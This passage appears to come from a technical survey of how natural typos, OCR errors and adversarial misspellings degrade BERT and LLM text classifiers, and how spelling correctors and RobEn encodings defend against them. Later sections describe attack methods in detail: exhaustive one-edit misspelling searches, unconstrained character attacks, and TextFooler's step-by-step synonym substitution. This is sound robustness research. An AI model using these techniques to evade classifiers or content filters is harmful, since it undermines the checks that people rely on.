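Krone and colleagues summarise the results as an average loss of 13.5% and an average gain of 11.5%. Both figures are in percentage points, since they are the plain averages of the twelve losses and the twelve gains above. But three of the twelve gains, for capitals on both datasets and synonyms on ATIS, make up 96% of the total gain. The other nine average half a point, and the two for misspellings average 0.3 points. The 11.5-point average mostly reflects the gains on capitals, so it is weak evidence that noise training protects a classifier from typos.

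The three large losses have specific causes. This version of BERT treats capital and lowercase letters differently, and its tokeniser splits "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", so a request in capitals reaches the model as fragments. On ATIS, the classifier had learned to rely on single words such as "fare" and "flight", and it failed when an annotator replaced them.

Misspellings did little harm to intent classification, though the loss of 1.5 points on ATIS is larger than the 0.2 that the paper's text gives as the maximum. ATIS is also easy to score well on, because 70.8% of its test requests have the same label, "flight" (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*). A program that always answered "flight" would score nearly as high as BERT did on capitals (73.1%).

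The same models also had to label slots, the details of a request such as the departure city or the time of day. Misspellings did lower the scores on this task, from 95.6 to 87.0 out of 100 on ATIS and from 96.3 to 91.2 on Snips. As in translation, each damaged word can cause its own error. Training on synthetic misspellings raised the scores to 94.3 and 95.3, even though the test misspellings were human. This recovered about four fifths of the loss, a larger share than in any of the translation experiments. The program that made the training errors took its error probabilities from real data, which may have helped.

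### Errors from scanned handwriting

Some noise enters when a machine transcribes the writer's text for the classifier. In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) studied essays by Chinese primary-school pupils. Schools photograph these essays and convert them to text with optical character recognition (OCR). The classifiers had to detect metaphor, personification and parallelism (the repetition of a grammatical pattern).

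The test noise here consisted of real recognition errors, left where the OCR programs made them, rather than injected ones. More than 20 people copied the test sentences by hand and photographed them, and two commercial OCR programs read the photographs, with error rates of 3.42% and 6.11%. The handwriting, however, came from paid copyists rather than the pupils.

For training, Xu and colleagues simulated such errors in three ways, all drawing on pairs of correct and scanned text:

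- One program replaced characters at random, using a table of how often OCR confuses each character with each other one.
- Another looked for the characters that most influenced the classifier and replaced those, using the same table.
- A neural network, trained on about 40,000 pairs, rewrote whole sentences as OCR might misread them.

The third method was meant to capture errors that depend on each other. In one real case, OCR misread a character in "the tortoise meditated", then interpreted the following characters to fit the mistake, and produced something like "jet black box".

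During training they also kept only the noisy copies that the classifier represented most differently from the originals, and they penalised the classifier for giving different outputs for a sentence and its noisy copy. Their baselines were random character edits and adversarial training with TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms.

They scored the results with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the classifier reports:

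$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Plain accuracy would be useless here because the figures of speech are rare. Only 48 of 2,063 sentences contain parallelism, so a classifier that never reported any would be 97.7% accurate. Averaging the published BERT scores over the three tasks, and over both OCR programs for scanned text, gives:

| Training data | F1, clean text | F1, scanned text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
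| Clean text only | 0.813 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| With random edits | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.038 |
| With TextFooler's output | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.037 |
| With all three simulations | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.030 |
| With the simulations and both further steps | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.022 |

The full method halves the gap between clean and scanned text, but simulating OCR errors accounts for only part of this improvement. On scanned text, the three simulations alone beat random edits by less than 0.01, and the two further steps add another 0.02. Xu and colleagues did not report random edits combined with those two steps, so it is unclear how much the realism of the simulated errors contributes.

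Training on the output of TextFooler, which searches for a classifier's weaknesses, also helped on scanned text, but barely more than training on random edits did. About half of the gain from TextFooler's output also appears on clean text.

These differences are all small when counted in sentences. With the worse OCR program, the classifier trained on clean text found 29 of the 48 examples of parallelism. TextFooler training and random edits each raised this to 33, and the full method raised it to 35. The ranking of the methods could easily change with another set of essays.

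### A more realistic typo generator

A BERT classifier has to learn its task from labelled examples. With the larger language models that followed, a developer can instead write a prompt that describes the task and lists the possible labels. The web text used to train these larger models may contain many misspellings, so one might expect typos to affect their accuracy less.

Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues at LMU Munich tested 18 models of this kind, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (October 2025). Their generator, MulTypo, works as follows:

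1. It multiplies the number of words in the text by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and the probability rises steadily from the second letter to the last.
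4. It replaces, deletes or transposes a letter, with probability 28.25% for each, or inserts one, with probability 15.25%. A wrong letter comes from the key to the left or right on the keyboard of that language, and a transposition only affects letters typed with different hands.
5. It halves the chance of picking the same word again and repeats the process until it has made enough typos.

The generator leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or as words, since a changed number would change the correct answer to a sum.

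Zhao and his co-authors asked people whether the resulting typos looked natural. English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard. But the generator imitates only physical keyboards, without autocorrection. It also can't handle Chinese, whose writers usually type the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) examines errors from this kind of input software in Japanese.

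### Inference and arithmetic at three noise levels

Two of the tasks in the multilingual study show the range of effects. One is natural language inference, a three-label classification task in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, the model solves school arithmetic problems by writing out the steps.

At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' average score on inference hardly changed. The OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost less than 10 points on inference even at 70%. On arithmetic, the Qwen models fell from about 40 to about 27 over the same range, and the Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at a rate of only 40%. Zhao and his co-authors conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. This makes sense, because a misreading early in a calculation carries over into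 later steps.

They give exact scores for one model, a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. For comparison, they also injected errors that people had made in Wikipedia:

| Typo rate | Inference, MulTypo | Inference, Wikipedia errors | Arithmetic, MulTypo | Arithmetic, Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
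| 40% | 49.3 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

Simulated typos lower this model's inference score almost as much as its arithmetic score, by 12.6 points compared with 15.0 between the first row and the last. But guessing among three labels would score about 33 on inference, while guessing the answer to a sum would score close to zero. Inference therefore loses more than half of its margin over guessing, and arithmetic loses just over a quarter. The claim that classification is robust holds at a 10% error rate, which is within the range found in the collections of real writing described earlier. It does not hold for text with almost as many typos as words, which few people write.

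The table is also one of the few direct comparisons of synthetic and injected natural noise on a classification task. At rates of 10% and 40%, the two inference scores differ by no more than two points, so for this task a simulator approximates human errors quite well. But on arithmetic, the difference at 40% is 6.5 points. Some of that may be due to the Wikipedia collection, which includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning.

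Across all the tasks, instruction-tuned models scored higher than the untuned versions but lost at least as much on noisy text. Including up to five worked examples in the prompt didn't narrow the gap between scores on clean and noisy text. Larger models were more robust in two of the three families. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested models on exam-style questions, found no clear relation between size and robustness.

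The effect of typos varied a good deal between languages. The Gemma models scored slightly higher on English with 10% typos than without, presumably by chance, while the Qwen models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali. Robustness measured in English is a poor guide to how a service will handle other languages.

### Forty-one models on the same requests

In July 2026, Ganesh and colleagues published a larger comparison on a task closer to everyday use. They tested 41 freely downloadable models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on nine sets of requests. They ran the noise tests on one set, MASSIVE, which contains voice-assistant requests with 60 possible intents. The prompt listed the intents without examples, and the model had to name the right one. These requests average seven words, so one typo damages a substantial part of the input.

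They altered 500 requests in four ways, all synthetic: adding random letter errors, converting to lowercase, removing punctuation and swapping neighbouring words. Among the 28 models that got at least a fair share of the clean requests right, removing punctuation had almost no effect, and swapping words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Letter errors lowered scores the most, by amounts that varied enormously between models. Converting to lowercase changed no model's score, which suggests that the requests were already in lowercase. The result is therefore no evidence that these models would cope with the capitals that BERT failed on.

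These are four of the models, with accuracy under typos obtained by subtraction:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 6.9 | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all 41 models, but typos reduced its accuracy nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos, and they recommend the newer model for text likely to contain them.

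The contrast between the two models is probably real, but the factor of nine is uncertain. A loss of 1.3 points is only six or seven requests out of 500, and Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once. If another set of typos lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by three points, the factor would be about four. They also give no typo rate, so we can't tell whether the noise was lighter or heavier than real typing. The last column of the table is approximate, because accuracies on 500 requests can differ only by multiples of 0.2 points, and none of the four losses is such a multiple.

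Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the test's strict rules for answers rather than a failure to understand the request. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the name of the intent after minor clean-up, and the model had at most 20 tokens to produce it. A typo could lead a model to comment on the request or invent a label. The token limit may be why the DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length before answering, did so badly. Ganesh and colleagues did not report how many answers were invalid.

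### Closed models and real typists

The models in that comparison are small, and most date from 2024 or before. Evidence on how typos affect the much larger models that companies offer only through their own services comes mainly from tasks other than classification. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-4o's average score on four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic by 0.080, from 0.878 to 0.798. The score of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model though no longer the newest, fell by 0.093, from 0.908. With extended reasoning switched on, its score fell by 0.147.

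The test closest to text classification was BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 90% to 82%. The GPT-4o results come from 100 questions per task, so this is a difference of eight questions, and the smaller differences between models could be due to chance. The results still show that typos can make a strong closed model less accurate, and they don't suggest that more reasoning would restore the lost accuracy.

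A limited search found no 2026 study that tests classifiers on typos recorded from real users, and no results for current closed models on ordinary text classification with typos, though either may exist. In all the recent experiments described here, a program placed the errors in the text, even when people had originally made them. Of these classification experiments, only the 2021 OCR study kept errors where they had originally occurred.

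It is hard to say how far classifiers have improved since BERT. In 2021, a BERT model trained on ATIS lost 1.5 points when 15% of the words were misspelled, less than most of the language models lost on MASSIVE five years later. The comparison isn't fair, because BERT had thousands of labelled examples and an easy set of labels, while the later models had only a prompt. Models have clearly improved in one respect, as they can now handle light noise on some classification tasks without any training on noisy text. Heavy noise, short texts and languages other than English still cause substantial losses.

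### Why clean accuracy is a poor guide

Let $c$ be a model's clean accuracy, $b$ the share of its correct answers that the noise turns into wrong ones, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the noise happens to turn into right ones. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{noise}} = c\,(1-b) + (1-c)\,r$$

A test on clean text measures $c$ but not $b$. If $r$ is negligible, then $b$ is 2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 16% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 50% for the DeepSeek model. Clean accuracy still sets a rough ceiling on accuracy with misspelled text, because a model that fails on most clean requests won't do well on misspelled ones. But among models with similar clean scores, differences in $b$ can easily outweigh differences in $c$.

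How much a classifier depends on single words affects $b$. On the requests that annotators later rewrote with synonyms, BERT's clean accuracy was 96.9% for ATIS and 98.8% for Snips. After the rewriting, its accuracy fell to 57.6% for ATIS but was still 98.3% for Snips. The ATIS classifier had learned a shortcut that works on clean text but fails when the key word changes, and a typo in that word can have the same effect.

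Familiarity with misspelled forms probably matters too. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, trained small BERT models on a version of Wikipedia with the inner letters of every word sorted alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". They tested the models on a standard set of language tasks, mostly classification, with the words scrambled the same way. After four times as much training, one of these models scored 0.709 on average, against 0.712 for a model trained and tested on normal text. Scrambled words therefore keep nearly all the information a classifier needs. An ordinary model does badly on them because it has not learned what the resulting tokens mean.

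Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of their results. Typos that followed the keyboard layout did less harm than random ones on reading comprehension and arithmetic, perhaps because the models' training text contained such typos. If so, two models could handle standard English equally well but differ in how many misspellings they had learned. None of these studies tests this directly, and one result from Krone and colleagues counts against a simple version of the explanation. They continued BERT's general training on books and Wikipedia text with 5% of the words misspelled, but its performance on misspelled requests barely changed. However, this extra training was short and used far less text than the web data used to train a current model.

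The recommendation to use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for typo-prone text also overlooks that a model can lose little accuracy to noise and still have low accuracy on noisy text. Suppose a share $p$ of all requests contains typos like those in the test. The expected accuracy is then $71.8 - 11.7p$ for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and $62.4 - 1.3p$ for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two are equal when $p = 9.4/10.4$, or about 0.90. Qwen2-7B-Instruct loses nine times as much accuracy to typos, but it is still the more accurate model unless more than about nine requests in ten contain them. Even if every request does, it is only one point behind.

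## Adversarial misspellings: a spelling corrector and a guaranteed encoding

Most of the typos so far were placed at random by a program, whereas an attack searches for a harmful one. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative. One chosen letter edit per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%. An attack can push accuracy below the 50% or so expected from guessing because a review counts as a failure if any one of many attempts succeeds.

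### One edit out of hundreds

The attack can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It changes only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it skips very common words. Pruthi and his co-authors took these limits from psychological studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. They checked 50 reviews that the attack had successfully altered. The sentiment was still clear in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

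The search over single edits is exhaustive, so 45.8% is the actual worst-case accuracy, not just an upper bound on it. About half of the reviews BERT had labelled correctly (44.5 of 90.3 points) therefore have at least one harmful edit, but the search result doesn't show how many each has. A random typo would lower BERT's accuracy by less than half a point if 1% of the permitted edits in those reviews were harmful, and by about nine points if 20% were. Pruthi and his co-authors did not test random typos on the classifier, so their experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

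Comparing types of edit shows how much a chosen typo differs from a random one. Sun and colleagues, whose program tried only several typos on each word, found that inserting a letter did the least damage. In Pruthi's experiment, insertions did the most damage. They alone lowered accuracy to 46.2%, while swaps alone lowered it to 64.1%. "Beautiful" has 6 possible inner swaps but about 200 possible insertions, and the attack needs only one harmful insertion, even if most of them are harmless.

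The number of options also explains why a cruder classifier was more robust than BERT. Pruthi and his co-authors tested a network that takes only whole words as input and treats every unfamiliar string as the same "unknown" word. Its accuracy was only 79.2% on clean text, but it was still 58.6% under the one-edit attack. Nearly all 200 insertions in "beautiful" become the same "unknown" word in this network, whereas BERT's tokeniser can turn them into many different sequences.

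A one-letter edit is less likely to change a classifier's label for a longer text. Jezabek and Singh (2022, *MockingBERT*) ran the same search on longer film reviews, where it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.6% to 66.8% and needed 1,574 queries to the classifier per review. Their own attack misspells up to 40 words that are much more common in one class of review than in the other. It lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 26.6% with 83 queries per review.

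### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Pruthi's defence is a normaliser. Its core is a word recogniser that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016). It works as follows:

1. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" get exactly the same description.
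2. A network reads the descriptions for the whole sentence, in both directions, and predicts the intended word at each position. It chooses from a vocabulary of 10,000 words or answers "unknown".
3. A fallback rule supplies a word wherever the answer was "unknown".
4. The classifier receives the resulting sentence.

To train the recogniser, Pruthi and his co-authors applied one of the four edits to each word of a set of film reviews and had the network predict the originals. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never occur in these training reviews, so the fallback rule matters. They compared three:

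- Pass-through leaves the word as the writer typed it.
- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

These are BERT's accuracies with each defence. The four middle columns allow one edit of the stated type, and the last column allows one edit of any type:

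| Defence | Clean | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 |
| Noise training | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 57.7 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 68.0 |
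| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

With the neutral fallback, accuracy under attack recovers to 75.0%, but accuracy on clean text falls by two points. Adversarial training barely helps, and noise training makes the classifier slightly worse under the full attack. Pruthi et al. observed that both kinds of training gave a low error on the training texts but did not generalise to attacks on new words. The recogniser is trained with the correct answer for every misspelled word, while a classifier gets only one label per review.

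Accuracy on swaps is 88.3%, the same as on clean text, because swapping inner letters doesn't change a word's description. With the neutral fallback, the classifier therefore receives the same sentence with or without the swap. Only the results for the other three edits depend on how well the network learned to correct misspellings.

The neutral fallback worked less well on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names with "a". Under a one-edit attack, accuracy was 84.5% with pass-through and 82.5% with the neutral fallback, although this test used only 200 sentence pairs.

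### Why the more accurate corrector lost

The background fallback corrects spelling more accurately. When every eligible word had a random edit, it left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the neutral fallback. Yet under attack the classifier scored 73.0% with the background fallback and 75.0% with the neutral one. Those scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 reviews, so the difference may be only four reviews. But the neutral fallback also beat the background one with the other three classifiers, by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

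Pruthi and his co-authors explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the permitted misspelled versions of a sentence $s$. The recogniser $W$ turns each into a corrected sentence, and $V$ converts that sentence into the form the classifier receives. If $\#_u$ counts the distinct results, then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

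A low sensitivity means the attacker's many misspellings become only a few distinct inputs to the classifier. For classifiers like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background fallback and 11.3% with the neutral one.

An invented example shows how this can outweigh accurate spelling correction. A classifier labels ten reviews correctly, and each review has one decisive word with ten permitted misspellings. In "a lovely film", corrector P restores "lovely" from eight of them, but changes "lobely" to "lonely" and "loely" to "lowly". It also restores eight of the ten misspellings in each of the other nine reviews. In five of the ten reviews, one of its two wrong words flips the label. Corrector Q restores only six misspellings of each word and changes the other four to "a". With "a" in place of the decisive word, the classifier can still label seven reviews correctly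 from the rest of the sentence, but it gets three wrong.

| | Corrector P | Corrector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings restored | 80% | 60% |
| Distinct results per word | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy with a random misspelling | 95% | 88% |
| Accuracy under attack | 50% | 70% |

P averages 95% accuracy on random misspellings, with five reviews at 100% and five at 90%. Q averages 88%, with seven at 100% and three at 60%. An attacker needs only one bad correction per review, so P fails on five reviews and Q on three. Q is therefore the better choice against attackers, although P is better for accidental typos. The real experiment may have the same reversal, since the background fallback restores more words, but nobody can tell without a test on random typos.

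Sensitivity figures are comparable only within one type of edit. Sensitivity can't fall below $1/n$, and $n$ varies with the type of edit because a word has few possible swaps and many possible insertions. The neutral fallback therefore has a sensitivity of 17.5% to swaps, even though they can't affect it, and only 0.8% to insertions, which can.

### How the recogniser's training matches the attack

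Pruthi's recogniser was trained on the same four edits that the attack uses, so its score under attack shows how well it handles unseen combinations of familiar typos. The translation experiments gave reason to doubt that such a score carries over to human errors. *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) later tested this by training the same type of recogniser on several kinds of noise and running it on essays by learners of English, which contained nearly 70,000 of the writers' own spelling mistakes in their original context.

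The recogniser corrected 64.2% of the learners' mistakes after training on random edits to inner letters, and 76.0% after training on a mixture of recorded misspellings and letter errors modelled on search-engine logs. On a second, smaller collection of essays, the figures were 66.2% and 80.3%. Even a version trained on more of the mixture corrected only 76.7% of the learners' mistakes, compared with 90.5% and 84.8% of new errors from the two programs that generated its training errors.

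Writers had misspelled 6.8% of the words in the essays. The recogniser that corrected more of these misspellings still left about 4% of all words wrong, as did the other one. It missed 24% of the misspellings, or 1.6% of all words, so the remaining 2.5% must be correct words that it changed. At those rates, it would introduce more errors than it fixed in any text with fewer than about 3% of words misspelled. This threshold is only a rough guide to Pruthi's film-review recogniser, because Jayanthi's group used a different vocabulary and training text. But *BERT-Defense* (2021) also found that Pruthi's defence introduced more mistakes into clean sentences than two other correctors did.

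Leaving the first and last letters untouched is a bigger departure from real typing. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, extracted 195,665 typos from searches in the business software HubSpot and found that they cluster towards the end of the query. They discarded typos that were just the beginning of the correct query, such as "jac" for "jack", so they probably undercounted missing last letters. In typos from the code-sharing site GitHub, Ubrangala, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers*, found that the chance of a missing letter rises steadily towards the end of the word. Errors in the first letter are thought to be rarer, though *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* cites a collection in which they made up 18% of misspellings, which its author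 thinks may be too high.

The recogniser relies heavily on a word's first and last letters. In an example from Sakaguchi's paper, it changed a misspelling of "researcher" that ended in "h" to "research", probably because of that last letter. Pruthi's test could not reveal this weakness because the attack never changes the first or last letter.

The keyboard edit, which replaces a letter with one on a neighbouring key, also misses a common kind of typo. Ubrangala and his co-authors found that people often replace a letter with one far away on the keyboard, as in "farward" for "forward", seemingly because of how the word sounds. They also trained a program to match misspelled searches to product names. It matched 62.25% of searches when trained on neighbouring-key typos and 62.37% when trained on random ones. Training on typos generated from real error statistics, from GitHub and other sources,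 raised this to about 65%.

### One code for a word and all its typos

Jones and colleagues' robust encodings (RobEn) assign a single code to words that could be confused through a typo. The classifier receives only the codes, so the defence doesn't have to guess the intended word. An attacker may alter any or all of the words, but in each word may only insert, delete or substitute one letter or swap two, leaving the first and last letters unchanged.

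Jones and colleagues build the codes by taking the 100,000 most frequent English words and linking any two that share a possible typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". The simpler version of RobEn gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of links, so every typo of a word has the same code as the word. But chains can be long, and they join words that nobody would confuse. "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code.

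The second version balances two goals. Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$ and $|B(w)|$ the number of different codes that $w$ and its typos can receive. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent one. Stability is high if typos rarely change a word's code:

$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

Fidelity is high if frequent words keep separate codes. Jones and his co-authors represent each word by a vector $v_w$ with a single 1 in its own position, and each code by the frequency-weighted average $\mu$ of its words' vectors:

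$$\mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{\mathrm{code}(w)}\rVert^2$$

The program starts with a separate code for each word and repeatedly merges the pair of codes that most improves $0.3\,\mathrm{Fid} + 0.7\,\mathrm{Stab}$, until no merger helps. The formula implies that merging two single words lowers fidelity by $2\rho_1\rho_2/(\rho_1+\rho_2)$, which is at most twice the frequency of the rarer word. Suppose "at" occurs 5,000 times per million words, "about" 2,000 times and "abet" once. In those units, merging "abet" with either of the others lowers the objective by about $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ through fidelity and raises it by 0.7 through stability, because the typos of "abet" then have one fewer code. Merging "at" with "about" as well would again add only 0.7 but subtract about 857. The program therefore merges "abet" with one of the two common words and keeps those two separate.

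Each code is written as its most frequent word, so BERT can read the coded sentences and train on them as usual. To guarantee a sentence's label, a program lists the codes that each word's typos can receive, forms every combination and runs the classifier on all of them. If the label is right each time, no permitted set of typos can change it. Testing every combination of raw misspellings would be infeasible, but there are few combinations of codes. For 66% of the film reviews there is only one, and most sentences have fewer than nine.

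Sperduti and Moreo illustrate the method with "brid" and "bidr" as typos of "bird", but it covers only "brid", because "bidr" has a different last letter.

### What the guarantee costs

Jones and his co-authors tested RobEn on six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They could not calculate worst-case accuracy for systems without codes, so they ran a simple greedy attack that edits one word at a time, tries a few typos for each word, and keeps the five most promising versions. The typo corrector is Pruthi's recogniser with the neutral fallback.

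| System with BERT | Clean accuracy | Under the greedy attack | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| Noise training | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| RobEn, linked words | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The corrector does much worse here than in Pruthi's own test because the attacker can now misspell every word. On film reviews, RobEn scored 80.7% with typos in any number of words, higher than the 75.0% Pruthi's defence scored against a single typo.

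Balanced RobEn lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average, about two points more than the corrector does. The loss is 10.7 points on film reviews and 15.5 on the largest natural language inference task. On the smallest inference task, which has two labels, the guaranteed accuracy is 49.8%, no better than guessing.

How much accuracy the codes lose depends on which typos they must handle. Jones and his co-authors built another set of codes to handle any reordering of a word's inner letters, the noise that Belinkov and Bisk called Mid. Few words differ only in the order of their inner letters, so few need to share a code. Clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy were both 81.4%.

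For ordinary typos, the accuracy RobEn loses on clean text may matter more than its guarantee. On film reviews, RobEn's accuracy is 83.1% on clean text and at least 80.7% with any noise in the permitted set. In Sun's experiment, unprotected BERT scored 86.1% with one typo in a random word and 74.8% with three. RobEn would therefore become more accurate than unprotected BERT somewhere between one and three typos per review. The two experiments used different typos, and Sun's program probably made its random ones too harmful, so the real threshold may be higher. Reviewers who aren't trying to fool the classifier seldom make that many typos in one sentence, even in a hurry.

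### Misspellings outside the permitted sets

Some of the commonest English misspellings fall inside both groups' permitted sets, and others fall outside one or both:

| Misspelling | Within Pruthi's one-edit attack | Within RobEn's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| "recieve" for "receive" | yes | yes |
| "definately" for "definitely" | no, "a" is not next to "i" | yes |
| "tommorow" for "tomorrow" | no, two edits | no, two edits |
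| "teh" for "the" | no, short word and new last letter | no, new last letter |
| "their" for "there" | no, new last letter | no, new last letter |
| "alot" for "a lot" | no, missing space | no, missing space |

A misspelling outside the permitted set doesn't necessarily cause a wrong label, but RobEn can handle it badly. If someone types "dilm" for "film", RobEn looks for words that begin with "d" and end with "m". "Dim" is one inserted letter away, so RobEn replaces "dilm" with the code for "dim", an unflattering word in a review. If a string isn't a permitted typo of any known word, RobEn replaces it with a blank.

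Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, measured how much both defences depend on the rules for permitted typos. Their attack looks for the most influential positions in a film review, tries every character there, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process. They first made it obey five rules similar to those in the original tests, then dropped one rule at a time. These are the attack success rates:

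| Rule dropped | Against Pruthi's corrector | Against RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit a word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Repeated edits to the same word hardly help the attacker against RobEn, so words like "tommorow" may be less of a problem than the formal guarantee implies. Edits to a word's first or last letter are a serious weakness. When its edits were unrestricted, the attack needed an average of 1.28 to defeat the corrector, slightly fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT with no defence.

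RobEn is also vulnerable to missing and misplaced spaces, which are common typing errors. Jezabek and Singh retrained it on film reviews and attacked up to ten words in each. Its accuracy was 75.8% on clean text and 72.6% under attack, but fell to 33.8% when the attack could also split and join words. BERT with no defence did slightly better under that same attack, at 38.8%.

An attacker chose all of these edits, and a random slip on a last letter will usually do far less harm. A limited search found no test of either defence on natural noise in a classification task. The closest evidence is the *NeuSpell* experiment on learners' essays, which measured how well words were corrected rather than how well texts were classified. RobEn has only its guarantee, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by the share of texts that contain a typo outside the permitted set. Suppose 1% of words contain such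 a typo, for example an error in the first or last letter or a wrong space. If these errors are independent, 18% of 20-word reviews contain at least one, and the guaranteed accuracy on film reviews falls from 80.7% to about 62%.

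## Word-substitution attacks and the defence scores built on them

A spelling corrector does not help against attacks that replace one correctly spelled word with another. Many published defence scores come from tests against such attacks, especially TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). One of their examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and these changes flipped the classifier's label.

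### How TextFooler works

TextFooler has no access to the inside of the classifier. It can submit any text and see the label and the classifier's confidence in it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label falls. The fall is the word's importance.
2. It sorts the words by importance and drops very common ones such as "the" and "when".
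3. For the most important word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words with similar meanings lie close together. It ignores any whose similarity to the original word is below 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1.
4. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
5. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and has a separate network compare the new sentence with the old one. Candidates that change the sentence too much drop out.
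6. If any candidate flips the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and returns to step 3 with the next word.

Write $F_y(x)$ for the classifier's confidence in label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

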